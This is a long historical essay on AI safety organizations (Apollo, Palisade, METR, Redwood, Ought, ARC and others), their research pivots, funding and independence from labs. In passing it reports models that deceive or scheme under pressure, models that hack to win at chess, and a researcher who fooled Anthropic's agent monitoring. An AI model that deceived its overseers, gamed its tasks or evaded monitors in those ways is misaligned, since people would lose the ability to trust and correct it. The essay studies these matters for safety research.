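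Apollo's first prominent result was a demonstration for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, in which a language model strategically deceived its users when put under pressure (Apollo Research, 2024). Apollo then tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and reported its findings alongside OpenAI's, according to Apollo's *18-month update* (2024). Apollo describes its 2024 research as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, meaning that they can covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such experiments show that a model can deceive in a situation researchers have arranged, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

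Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* announced that its research agenda had moved from testing for scheming to a "Science of Scheming", which studied whether future models will develop misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Its other main lines of work were monitoring and governance. Interpretability, which had been half of the original plan, no longer had a separate programme. Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office and hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year.

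Apollo also stopped being a nonprofit in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission as well as profit. It took money from investors and began building a product that watches AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold that seat.

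Apollo's founders had discussed taking a commercial route in 2023. They were unsure then whether reducing catastrophic risk was fully compatible with making a profit, and wrote that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything. Their decision would depend on how much philanthropic money they could get and whether they found a product that increased safety. In 2026 Apollo gave the market and the need for scale as its reasons for going commercial. It noted that it had always kept the option open, but beyond describing its new board seat and sympathetic investors, it did not explain why it now worried less about the incentives. A company that sells monitoring to AI developers has a commercial reason to keep them happy, and it is too early to tell how well one independent director can counter that.

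### Palisade Research

Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers and the public, so it combines experiments with the kind of outreach that MIRI took up in 2023. Its founding director, Jeffrey Ladish, had helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his own consulting company, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025). When Palisade advertised for its first engineers, its team was Ladish, a chief of staff and a part-time treasurer. Its later work includes a study of AI models that cheat at chess by hacking. Volkov's *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (2025) explained that Palisade records every exchange with a model and keeps all the data because controversial findings have to survive close scrutiny. It has stayed small. In *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, a fundraiser for its 2026 budget, Palisade hoped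 to add two to four engineers and two or three people for science communication.

### Is founding a group an update?

The first of the four questions about an announcement is what view the organization held before. A new group has no earlier view, so any change of mind must have happened among its founders, its funders or its parent organization.

The founders of ARC Evals, Apollo and FAR did not say in their founding statements that GPT-3 or GPT-4 had changed their view of what advanced AI would look like. ARC Evals wrote that "even the most capable public AI models don't seem capable of fairly basic steps" towards replicating on their own. Apollo's founders also thought that existing models were not yet capable enough to cause the harms they feared. Both groups started because they expected this to change. By 2022 all three took it for granted that current machine-learning systems were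 worth studying. If language models ever persuaded them of this, it happened earlier and they did not describe it.

Some of the founders had little to revise. FAR's founders were already doing experiments as academics. Barnes had worked on safety inside a lab and went on studying the labs' models from outside. ARC Evals justified that move by arguing that if a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it can't be left to its developer alone. Someone could hold that belief about who should judge AI models without any particular view of agent foundations. Hobbhahn changed subject more than the others, since his doctorate was about making a statistical approach to machine learning fast enough for large problems.

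ARC hosted an experimental project while continuing its theoretical work, so it did not have to change its mind. Open Philanthropy may have changed its views, but a foundation can fund experiments while remaining confident in mathematical research. How it divided its money over several years would be clearer evidence of a change than its first grants to two new groups.

Some of the large shift in the number of alignment researchers doing experiments rather than theory came from new people joining the field, not from theorists changing their minds. In early 2020 MIRI was still the largest alignment nonprofit. By early 2026 METR had 30 people and FAR.AI had 15 researchers, and neither group had ever worked on agent foundations.

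### Depending on the labs

METR and Apollo need access to models before release and information about how the labs use them, which only the labs can provide. Critics worry that this dependence will make the evaluators avoid offending the companies they are supposed to judge.

The early tests of GPT-4 and Claude justified part of that worry. Some people took them for audits, but METR later called them informal pilots that provided no meaningful oversight. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the better terms METR had by then for its assessment of the four companies.

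| | Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Assessment of four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | For GPT-4, several early versions, but not the final one, and no chance to retrain it | Each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning |
| Publication | A nondisclosure agreement, and no right to tell outsiders the findings | No company could veto the report, but each could remove its own non-public information |
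| Link to release | No formal expectation that the results would affect it | Not tied to any release |

METR acknowledged the limits of the newer arrangement. Any company could have left the project without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR objected to relatively few of the redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices. One reader responded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

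METR responds that it stands by its conclusions and that the companies do not pay it. They do give it free use of their models, which is worth a good deal to a research group. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the example that it was open to some donations from individual lab employees. METR has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Other ties are harder to end, since METR has to hire people who could earn far more at a lab, and Karnofsky, its early adviser, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. FAR.AI sets a different limit on industry funding. One of its main funders is the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

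METR's publications partly support both sides. It has published findings unflattering to the labs. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring of its AI agents with modest effort, though full monitoring of the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. In October 2026, after a similar exercise with Redwood, METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring too. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developer. The three it did alone were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

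Apollo has responded to the problem by asking for more access. In September 2026 it argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that evaluators need to work inside a company with the same access as its employees. In November it announced a pilot that would place six evaluators at OpenAI for four months, with public reports on both the findings and the limits of the arrangement, according to a notice on the page for Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). Evaluators inside a company will see more, but they will also depend more on its goodwill as long as it is free to end the arrangement. METR has said that whether it expands this kind of work depends partly on whether governments require companies to give evaluators access.

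## Redwood Research's successive changes of programme

Between 2021 and 2023, Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave up two research programmes after disappointing results and moved on to a third. Groups that run experiments should find out sooner than theorists whether their plans are working, and Redwood is a good test of this.

Redwood began this research in mid-2021. Buck Shlegeris, its chief technology officer, had worked at MIRI on the research that MIRI was then giving up. In October, when Redwood had ten staff, it held a public question-and-answer session in which someone asked its leaders to imagine that it was 2027 and they had failed. One of them gave three possible explanations: Redwood had carried out its research badly, its projects had been too hard, or the projects had succeeded but were useless because Redwood was confused about alignment. The leader called the last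 of these "a big risk".

### The injury project

Paul Christiano, who sat on Redwood's board, suggested the first project, based on his division of alignment into two problems. The first is that people may be unable to judge whether an AI system's actions are good. Redwood worked on the second, which is that a system that nearly always behaves well may still cause a catastrophe on a rare occasion when it doesn't, even if people can judge its actions perfectly during training.

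Redwood used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was never supposed to introduce an injury to any character. Engineers count reliability in nines, so three nines means a system works 99.9% of the time. Christiano spoke of ten to thirty nines, where ten means one failure in ten billion. Redwood's staff were unsure how many to aim for, but wanted enough that they would have to invent something new.

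Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiments at OpenAI, led the project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a system in which one model proposed sentences and another, the classifier, estimated the chance that each sentence described or implied a new injury. The system kept drawing proposals until the classifier accepted one. Because a classifier could be perfectly safe by rejecting everything, Redwood also required that human raters like the accepted sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The classifier could be strict enough to reject over half of the proposals with almost no loss of quality.

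The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause a model to make mistakes and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote 1,492 short passages intended to describe an injury without the classifier detecting it. GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce another 12,514. Finally, Redwood gave the contractors a tool that suggested replacements for any word they clicked, starting with those that most lowered the classifier's estimate that the passage contained an injury. They used it to produce 4,904 more passages.

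| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences that passed the filter on ordinary stories | About 0.003% | About 0.002%, with a large margin of error |
| Average time to fool the classifier with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained a new injury. The filter removed nearly all of them and reached 99.99% reliability, but ordinary training and a strict threshold had achieved this before any adversarial training. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. It doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, but a person with the right tool could still find one in under half an hour.

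### An overly positive report and its correction

Redwood Research announced the results in May 2022 and presented them as a success. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of AI systems behaving well in training and later turning against their developers. It also reported that finding one failure would cost about $10,000 by random sampling and $8 with the new tool.

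One reader of the announcement asked whether the project had actually worked, because he had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude and saw a doubling. Another objected to comparing the effort needed with the tool to that needed with random sampling, since people trying to fool the classifier without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. Ziegler's team then measured the tool's effect directly and found that it cut the average time needed to fool the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13. The May version of the paper had reported a tenfold gain from an informal experiment. In the final version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the researchers put the measured times in the abstract and removed the fall from 2.4% to 0.003%.

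In August, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Redwood Research published a full correction in September, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood wrote that it "fell well short" of its target of a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injury. It regretted giving a misleading impression and added a warning to the top of its May announcement.

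Redwood also published a new failure of the classifier. A staff member had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

Redwood gave several reasons for the failure:

- It had told contractors to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a passing mention of a throat slit the day before. The classifier never trained on the worst failures.
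- It had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so they could repeat the same tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognize those tricks and little else.
- The task partly tested reading comprehension. A small model that fails to understand that someone got hurt is making an honest mistake, and a larger model might fix that without teaching anyone much about alignment.

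Because of these flaws, Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training cannot work. So in the September post it stated the project's original aim, gave the evidence and admitted failure, but did not report a change of view about the wider approach. Redwood still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophes, and it moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised on those tasks, later wrote that Redwood stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted.

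In a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, which Redwood Research published in January 2026, Shlegeris attributed the tone of the May announcement to pressure he had felt to project strength and competence. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff, and he thought Anthropic was presenting its own work dishonestly. He now considers it foolish to have competed on those terms. He credited Holden Karnofsky, another board member, with the most helpful criticism of the announcement. Competition for staff therefore affected how Redwood reported a result before it affected what the group studied.

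### Causal scrubbing

Redwood began working on interpretability before its leaders recognized that the injury project was failing. In late 2021 they thought the project had gone pretty well, and they divided the group between adversarial training and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in detail the computations inside a network. Redwood took up interpretability because it saw an opportunity, though the order of its publications could suggest that it was responding to the classifier's failure. Anthropic's researchers had shared unpublished work, Christiano thought the direction was reasonable, and Shlegeris believed it suited his talent for mathematical concepts.

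Explanations in this field usually say that one part of a network finds some information and another part uses it. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues pointed out that there had been little work on how well such explanations account for what a model does. They proposed testing an explanation by taking a part of the network that it implies does not matter for a task and replacing that part's activity with its activity on an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform no worse.

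Redwood's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* works through an example from a tiny two-layer model. The model split the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Given a text that had already mentioned Mr. Dursley, it had to predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs". According to the standard explanation, a component in the first layer labels each token with the one before it, so the earlier "ley" is labelled "urs". A component in the second layer, called an induction head, then finds a token whose label matches the current token and copies the token it has found.

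The researchers measured the model's average prediction error, or loss, on text where this kind of copying tends to help. They scored an explanation by the share of the induction heads' contribution that survived the replacements:

score = (L_without − L_test) / (L_without − L_original).

Here L_original is the loss of the intact model, 0.160. L_without is the loss when the induction heads' whole output comes from an unrelated text, 0.213. L_test is the loss when the researchers replace only what the explanation treats as irrelevant. A perfect explanation would give an L_test of 0.160 and score 100%. The standard explanation scored 35%, so L_test fell only to about 0.194.

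Each claim in the standard explanation scored higher by itself than the whole explanation did. The claim about what the induction heads copy scored 90%, the claim about labels 79%, and the claim about what determines the heads' search target 51%. Small errors in each claim added up when the researchers tested the claims together. The model also used information that the standard explanation leaves out, such as whether several tokens in a row matched. Adding such details raised the score to 62%, then 76%, then 91%.

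A higher score does not always mean a better explanation. If an explanation treats every part of the network as relevant, the researchers replace nothing and it scores 100% without explaining anything. Redwood was unhappy with the 91% version for this reason, and preferred a more specific one that scored 86%. The percentages can also overstate how good an explanation is. In another small model, which judged whether brackets were balanced, an explanation scored 72% but left the model with a higher loss than if it had given the same answer every time.

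Greenblatt came to a similar conclusion by another method. He studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this behaviour because it matters a lot to a model's overall performance, whereas researchers often pick ones that look easy to explain. He found many small rules, some of which partly cancelled others out, and no compact way to describe them. Greenblatt thought other researchers often found one real mechanism and took it for the whole explanation, without asking how much of the effect it produced. Redwood never published most of this work.

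### Leaving interpretability

According to Shlegeris, Redwood applied causal scrubbing to explanations that researchers had given over the years, and the low scores "kind of shook us". In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability training programme for junior researchers, Shlegeris asked himself whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He became steadily more doubtful.

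Low scores were not decisive, since a new science may reasonably start with poor explanations. Redwood's leaders also listed the safety problems interpretability was supposed to solve. For most of these problems, they could think of an easier method, or at least one that did not need a detailed explanation people could understand. In the first half of 2023 they looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage over studying its inputs and outputs. The simplest methods often did best. In a project on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, for instance, simple methods beat the more elaborate ones Redwood had tried first.

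Later in 2023, Redwood turned to safeguards meant to prevent a disaster even if a model is misaligned.

Redwood rethought its programme in December 2022 mainly because its work had gone worse than expected and its leaders no longer thought that success would help as much as they had hoped. ChatGPT had come out only weeks earlier, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not give it as a reason for the decision.

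By 2026 Greenblatt and Shlegeris had become more critical of the original choice. Greenblatt suggested that Redwood should have decided to "not do interpretability", and Shlegeris agreed. Shlegeris thought Redwood had built a programme around his own mathematical ability when other skills mattered more. In his view, it should have started with simple experiments on basic questions, or spent more time thinking about how AI would develop and which modest precautions a hurried company might neglect. Greenblatt put more of the blame on poor research habits, such as spending too long on computing tools and not knowing when to give up.

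This is a judgement about Redwood more than about interpretability. Greenblatt thought larger models were mostly no easier to explain, but he cautioned that his results might not fully carry over to them. Shlegeris still considers this kind of research worthwhile, though for different reasons than in 2021. Greenblatt also wondered whether Redwood had overcorrected and was now doing too little ambitious research that would have an obvious and very large effect if it succeeded.

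### The anonymous critique of 2023

In March 2023, an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. By the group's count, Redwood had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the total paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organizations. The research staff had fallen from a peak of 15 to 10, and around ten people had been laid off or had left.

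The critics attributed much of the trouble to a lack of senior machine-learning researchers. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, and Shlegeris had a limited background in the field. The critics thought more experienced people would have expected the injury project to fail. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist deliberate attacks, but even the best classifiers still got under half of the images right on a standard test when an attacker made barely visible changes. Redwood was attempting a harder version of the problem.

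Critics welcomed Redwood's willingness to drop a failing agenda, but called at least two of its pivots unnecessarily disruptive because people lost their jobs each time. They also questioned the interpretability training programme. Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply methods it did not intend to pursue for more than another six months.

Steinhardt replied that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. He said that after a project fails, anyone can explain convincingly why the failure was obvious, and that people had predicted failure for many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but worked on it badly, and should have realized within a month or two that its approaches were not working. He rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, though weaker at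 experiments. Some of the critics said they had changed their minds about Shlegeris.

Steinhardt had advised Redwood, so he was not a neutral judge, but his point about hindsight was fair. He also conceded to the critics that some of the delay came from the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research, and that it once spent weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. The critics clarified that they did not object to Redwood's choice of research problem, only to starting without a new idea for solving it.

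Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, answered that the research should not be judged against the total, because a third of it had paid for Constellation. He argued that most of Redwood's expected value lay in futures where it got more research out of each dollar than it had so far. He also thought the classifier was better compared with research in which people wrote difficult examples for language models than with work on image classifiers. One such model, from Meta, had seemed to him much easier to fool than Redwood's. That supports the quality of Redwood's classifier, but Redwood had set out to build one that never failed, and the comparison does not show progress toward that goal.

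The critics thought Redwood's pivots did too much damage, while Steinhardt thought Redwood pivoted too late. Both complaints are consistent with Redwood committing many people to a plan before trying it on a small scale. Shlegeris came to much the same view, and wished that Redwood had assumed its first project would go badly and had chosen one that took a month.

Money might also have played a part. Redwood never received $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had promised it, and FTX collapsed in November 2022, a month before the rethink. Redwood did receive $10 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The missing grant could help explain why Redwood cut staff, but it poorly explains why Redwood left interpretability, since experiments on tiny models are cheap.

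### How much to trust the account from 2026

Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave their account of the decision three years after making it. By then they had a newer programme that they considered more successful, and people in that position tend to remember earlier work as a series of mistakes that led to the right answer. Shlegeris also said that he did not remember every detail of the injury project and wished he had better records of what people at Redwood had thought and when.

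At least one detail fits poorly with what Redwood wrote at the time. In the report on induction heads, the researchers said their scores, including the 35%, "weren't very surprising to us". They had asked some of the people who developed the standard explanation to guess the result, and those guesses were also roughly right. Shlegeris may have been thinking of other explanations that Redwood tested, or he may have been more surprised than the colleagues who wrote the report. He may also remember more surprise than he felt at the time, because it makes a good turning point in the story.

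Other parts of the account are easier to trust. The two men had little to gain by calling their own research silly and badly directed, and the low scores they described were published. The anonymous critics, who had no reason to help Redwood, reported in March 2023 that it was moving away from interpretability, which puts the change within about three months of the date Shlegeris gave. The account is therefore good evidence that the decision followed disappointing results, but weaker evidence of how much the scores mattered compared with the list of easier methods.

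The predictions from October 2021 are another check, because nobody could revise them afterwards. In September 2022, Redwood blamed the injury project's failure mostly on poor execution, the first possibility on its leader's list. By 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were also describing something close to the "big risk" that the work would succeed but be useless, since they doubted that good interpretability work would have been the best use of Redwood's time. Redwood took four months to correct the May announcement publicly, but three years to give this full an account of why it left interpretability. Junior researchers who entered the field in between had to choose their projects without that account and without most of Greenblatt's findings about "is" and "was".

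## Theory groups that adapted or continued

MIRI and Redwood dropped research programmes that had disappointed them, but several other groups kept their central ideas through the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ought turned its idea into a commercial product. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued its theoretical work after METR split off, and two smaller groups, Timaeus and one led by Vanessa Kosoy, still work on the mathematics of learning.

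### Ought's experiments with people

Ought studied factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small parts that people can work on and check separately. It wanted each part to need so little context that someone could supervise it without knowing the overall question (Ought, 2018). If this worked, people could check an AI system's answer to a question they could not answer themselves.

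In 2018 language models were too weak to split up tasks and solve the parts, so Ought had human participants do it. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch, including that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that any interesting task had broken into an enormous number of pieces.

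In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered rival answers. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers to it in the same way.

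By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the honest expert reliably won. One game ran for more than two months, involved 195 assignments by 22 people, and never reached a verdict.

Ought then tried something simpler with film reviews by Roger Ebert. One expert read a review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert picked quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought (2020) reported these results:

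| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. Even judges who saw only the claim, with no evidence for it, scored 55%. With two other settings Ought tried, accuracy was 59% and 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle".

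Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation.

Ought proposed larger arguments and better instructions for the next round, but later mentioned in a forum post that it had ended these experiments at the end of 2019. A reader commented on Ought's forum summary of the film-review results, asking whether this was the final update and what it implied for the whole approach, but got no answer there.

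Someone at Ought later gave a fuller explanation when asked why it built a product instead of working directly on alignment. Choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method, and when an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether splitting the task had failed or they had picked a poor test. These problems hindered progress but didn't show that factored cognition doesn't work, and 49 arguments about film reviews could hardly have shown that.

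### What GPT-3 changed

Ought stopped its main experiments about five months before GPT-3 came out. It then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Users could enter probabilities for a range of outcomes, record their reasons and see what else followed from those probabilities.

*Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) presented Ought's forecasting work as a continuation of its alignment work. A forecast about the distant future gives no quick feedback, so developers can't train a system simply by rewarding correct answers and need some way to judge the reasoning. Ought called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thought to machines, and planned to automate the forecaster's steps one at a time. The post mentioned GPT-3 only in passing, as an impressive example of learning by imitation. Ought doubted that imitation alone would take machines far beyond human ability.

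Two months later, Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* asked for volunteers to try something more ambitious. A user would show GPT-3 a few examples of a research step, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones, and Elicit would repeat that step across thousands of publications or datasets.

In an essay for the OECD, Ought's leaders, Byun and Stuhlmüller, show why this had not been practical before. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 two definitions, each followed by the word it defined, and then a third definition, "A person or thing that precipitates an event or change". GPT-3 produced "Catalyst", while GPT-2 missed the pattern and produced "A firestorm later".

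Jungwon Byun described how the product changed in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 interview with Latent Space. Forecasters had more trouble doing the research behind their beliefs than putting numbers on them, and GPT-3 was general enough to help with research. The founders had considered literature reviews before choosing forecasting, but had expected too many competitors. They returned to the idea in 2021 because nearly everyone who signed up asked for it.

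GPT-3 changed who did the small steps and what Ought's product was for. It didn't end the experiments with people, and Ought did not get the idea of splitting up reasoning from it. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, told Latent Space that no new model had ever made them change their plan entirely, because they had always expected machines to reach human level. Byun saw GPT-3 as a bigger change, a sign that it was time to build such tools. GPT-4 mostly made an existing product more accurate.

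### Had Ought left alignment?

One forum user was confused about how Elicit related to alignment. The user wrote that Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas and had since moved to a product that seemed really cool but not very related to alignment.

A co-founder said Elicit had two purposes. It was a test of whether systems that split tasks into steps could keep up with one large system trained on final results. It was also meant to make AI more useful for research on AI policy and other questions where nobody can quickly check the answer.

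In April 2022, Ought argued that training a whole system on outcomes may teach it to make its results look good. Developers could instead build a system from steps that people understand, and supervise each step. Ought's tool Elicit handled literature reviews this way. One model searched for papers, others summarized abstracts or extracted details such as the number of participants, and a user could inspect each stage.

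This connection to alignment is real, but it depends on a strong assumption that people could split nearly every problem that came up in aligning an advanced system. A single important part that nobody could split might ruin the result. A critic of factored cognition pointed out that production lines and competitive markets split some problems very well, but that this is weak evidence about problems in general. Elicit's success with literature reviews doesn't show that the assumption holds, since researchers already divided that job into steps before they had AI.

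Another reader worried that a better research assistant would speed up dangerous AI research. Ought replied that any tool useful enough to do that would also be very useful for safety research. It planned to favor safety by focusing on safety researchers, but admitted that it was not yet doing this very well. The reply makes it plausible that benefits and harms would grow together, but not that the benefits would be larger.

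Ought's staff also acknowledged that the features users most wanted sometimes taught them nothing new about alignment, and that the best way to solve a product problem was sometimes to use a bigger model. In August 2022, one of them guessed that it would be harder to make good choices in such cases at a for-profit company.

### Elicit becomes a company

Thirteen months later, Elicit became a public benefit corporation. Ought (2023) announced that its board, made up of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had sold the nonprofit's intellectual property to the new company after an independent valuation. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, which raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in the company but expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if the company paid its investors well.

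The board's main reason was that a company could raise money and grow. By then, according to Elicit, more than 200,000 researchers used the product every month, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2021. FTX's collapse in November 2022 may also have contributed, since an EA Forum profile of Ought lists $5 million from the FTX Future Fund as its largest source of funding by July of that year. The board did not mention this, and a popular product might have attracted investors anyway.

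Elicit still has some connection to the original question. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which he asked several AI systems to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards, general chatbots answered that they had not analysed all 100. To avoid this problem, Elicit has a model write the procedure as a short program, which the software then runs on every paper.

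That safeguard is useful, but it is more modest than Ought's hope in 2022 of moving machine learning away from training on outcomes. Elicit now builds procedures around powerful models that other companies train mostly on outcomes. Asked whether it is better to check the process or the output, Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that "this question is still open". Elicit's customers include seven of the twenty largest life sciences firms, and most of its work for them is ordinary research support.

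### ARC and the hidden diamond

ARC's work stayed more theoretical. In December 2021, ARC described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the report.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show after each action it might take. A thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the system may need to represent the theft inside its network, but a person watching the screen sees a diamond.

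ARC wanted to train a "reporter", another network that would read the system's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that has learned to predict what a person watching the screen would say. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when people most need an honest answer.

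The researchers would propose a training method and then try to think of any plausible way for it to fail. One convincing story was enough to reject it. This is much faster than running an experiment, and it does not require a model capable of fooling anyone. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem.

### Heuristic arguments

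Later that year, ARC turned to the more basic question of what would count as an explanation of a network's behaviour. Mathematical proof is usually too demanding a standard, so ARC studied the looser reasoning that mathematicians use to guess an answer before they can prove it. They treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and then correct the estimate.

Prime numbers give a simple example. Near one billion, about one whole number in 20.7 is prime. If the chances for n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in

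20.7 × 20.7 ≈ 430

tries. But if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 215. A similar correction for multiples of three lowers it to about 1 in 290. With all the other primes included it settles near 1 in 325, which agrees well with actual counts. Unlike a step in a proof, each of these arguments can be overturned by the next, but together they explain the number.

ARC wants to do something similar for neural networks. The method would follow typical values through the layers, keep track of the connections that matter and estimate what the network does on average, without running it on many inputs. It might then estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare to turn up in any test. It might also help with the vault, because if the diamond appears on the screen for a different reason than it did during training, that could be a warning even if nobody knows the reason.

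In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested ways to estimate how often real but small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular very unlikely token. The true chance was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity gave better estimates than random sampling, but searching for inputs likely to produce the token, then correcting for that selection, worked better still. Extrapolation was closer to ARC's theoretical approach, so the results were more encouraging about whether the problem could be solved than about ARC's way of solving it.

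In November 2025 ARC researcher Eric Neyman judged that his group was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first worked there in 2022. He credited a narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling allows with the same amount of computing. A few months later ARC published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as a challenge to anyone trying to explain them. Their small size is a better indication than Neyman's judgement of how far the research is from explaining a model like GPT-4.

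ARC expects training methods that work on today's models to fail on more capable ones, and it wants an approach that would apply to any trained network. Because this case for theory did not depend on which kind of AI would succeed, ARC had no reason to change its research focus after GPT-4. The programme continued under Hilton after Christiano, ARC's founder, left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

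The most serious doubt is whether the explanations exist in a usable form. At Redwood, Greenblatt had found no compact explanation even for the choice between "is" and "was". ARC can reply that its explanations could be as large as the networks they explain and need not be readable, because a computer would find and use them. That answers Greenblatt's difficulty in principle, but the search for explanations must then be efficient enough to run alongside the training of a frontier model, and ARC has not shown that it can be.

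### The learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy's work is further from existing models. She wants mathematical guarantees about agents that learn, such as a limit on how much worse an agent does than one that understood its environment from the start. Many standard guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

Infra-Bayesianism, her work with Appel that MIRI had singled out in 2020, relaxes this assumption by letting a hypothesis be incomplete. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. An ordinary Bayesian agent would settle on a single number, while an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and picks the action with the best worst case. It would therefore pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. Such guarantees can hold even though the agent has no exact model of the weather.

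Kosoy continues because experiments on current models can't by themselves show whether a method will still work on a much more capable system, and a general theory of learning agents might. GPT-4 made that question more urgent but didn't answer it. Several people joined the work as MIRI was leaving the field. In mid-2024 ALTER, which supported the programme, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel and that Gergely Szucs was applying the theory to the interpretation of quantum physics. Junior researchers were studying how learning agents might bargain. The programme was also separating from ALTER.

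ALTER described the directions as promising but reported no additional concrete outputs for that half-year. The programme has produced theorems, but no notable result on a real language model. Its guarantees apply to idealized agents, and nobody knows how to check whether a network trained by gradient descent meets the conditions they require. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, this gap may matter more than any flaw in the mathematics.

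### Timaeus

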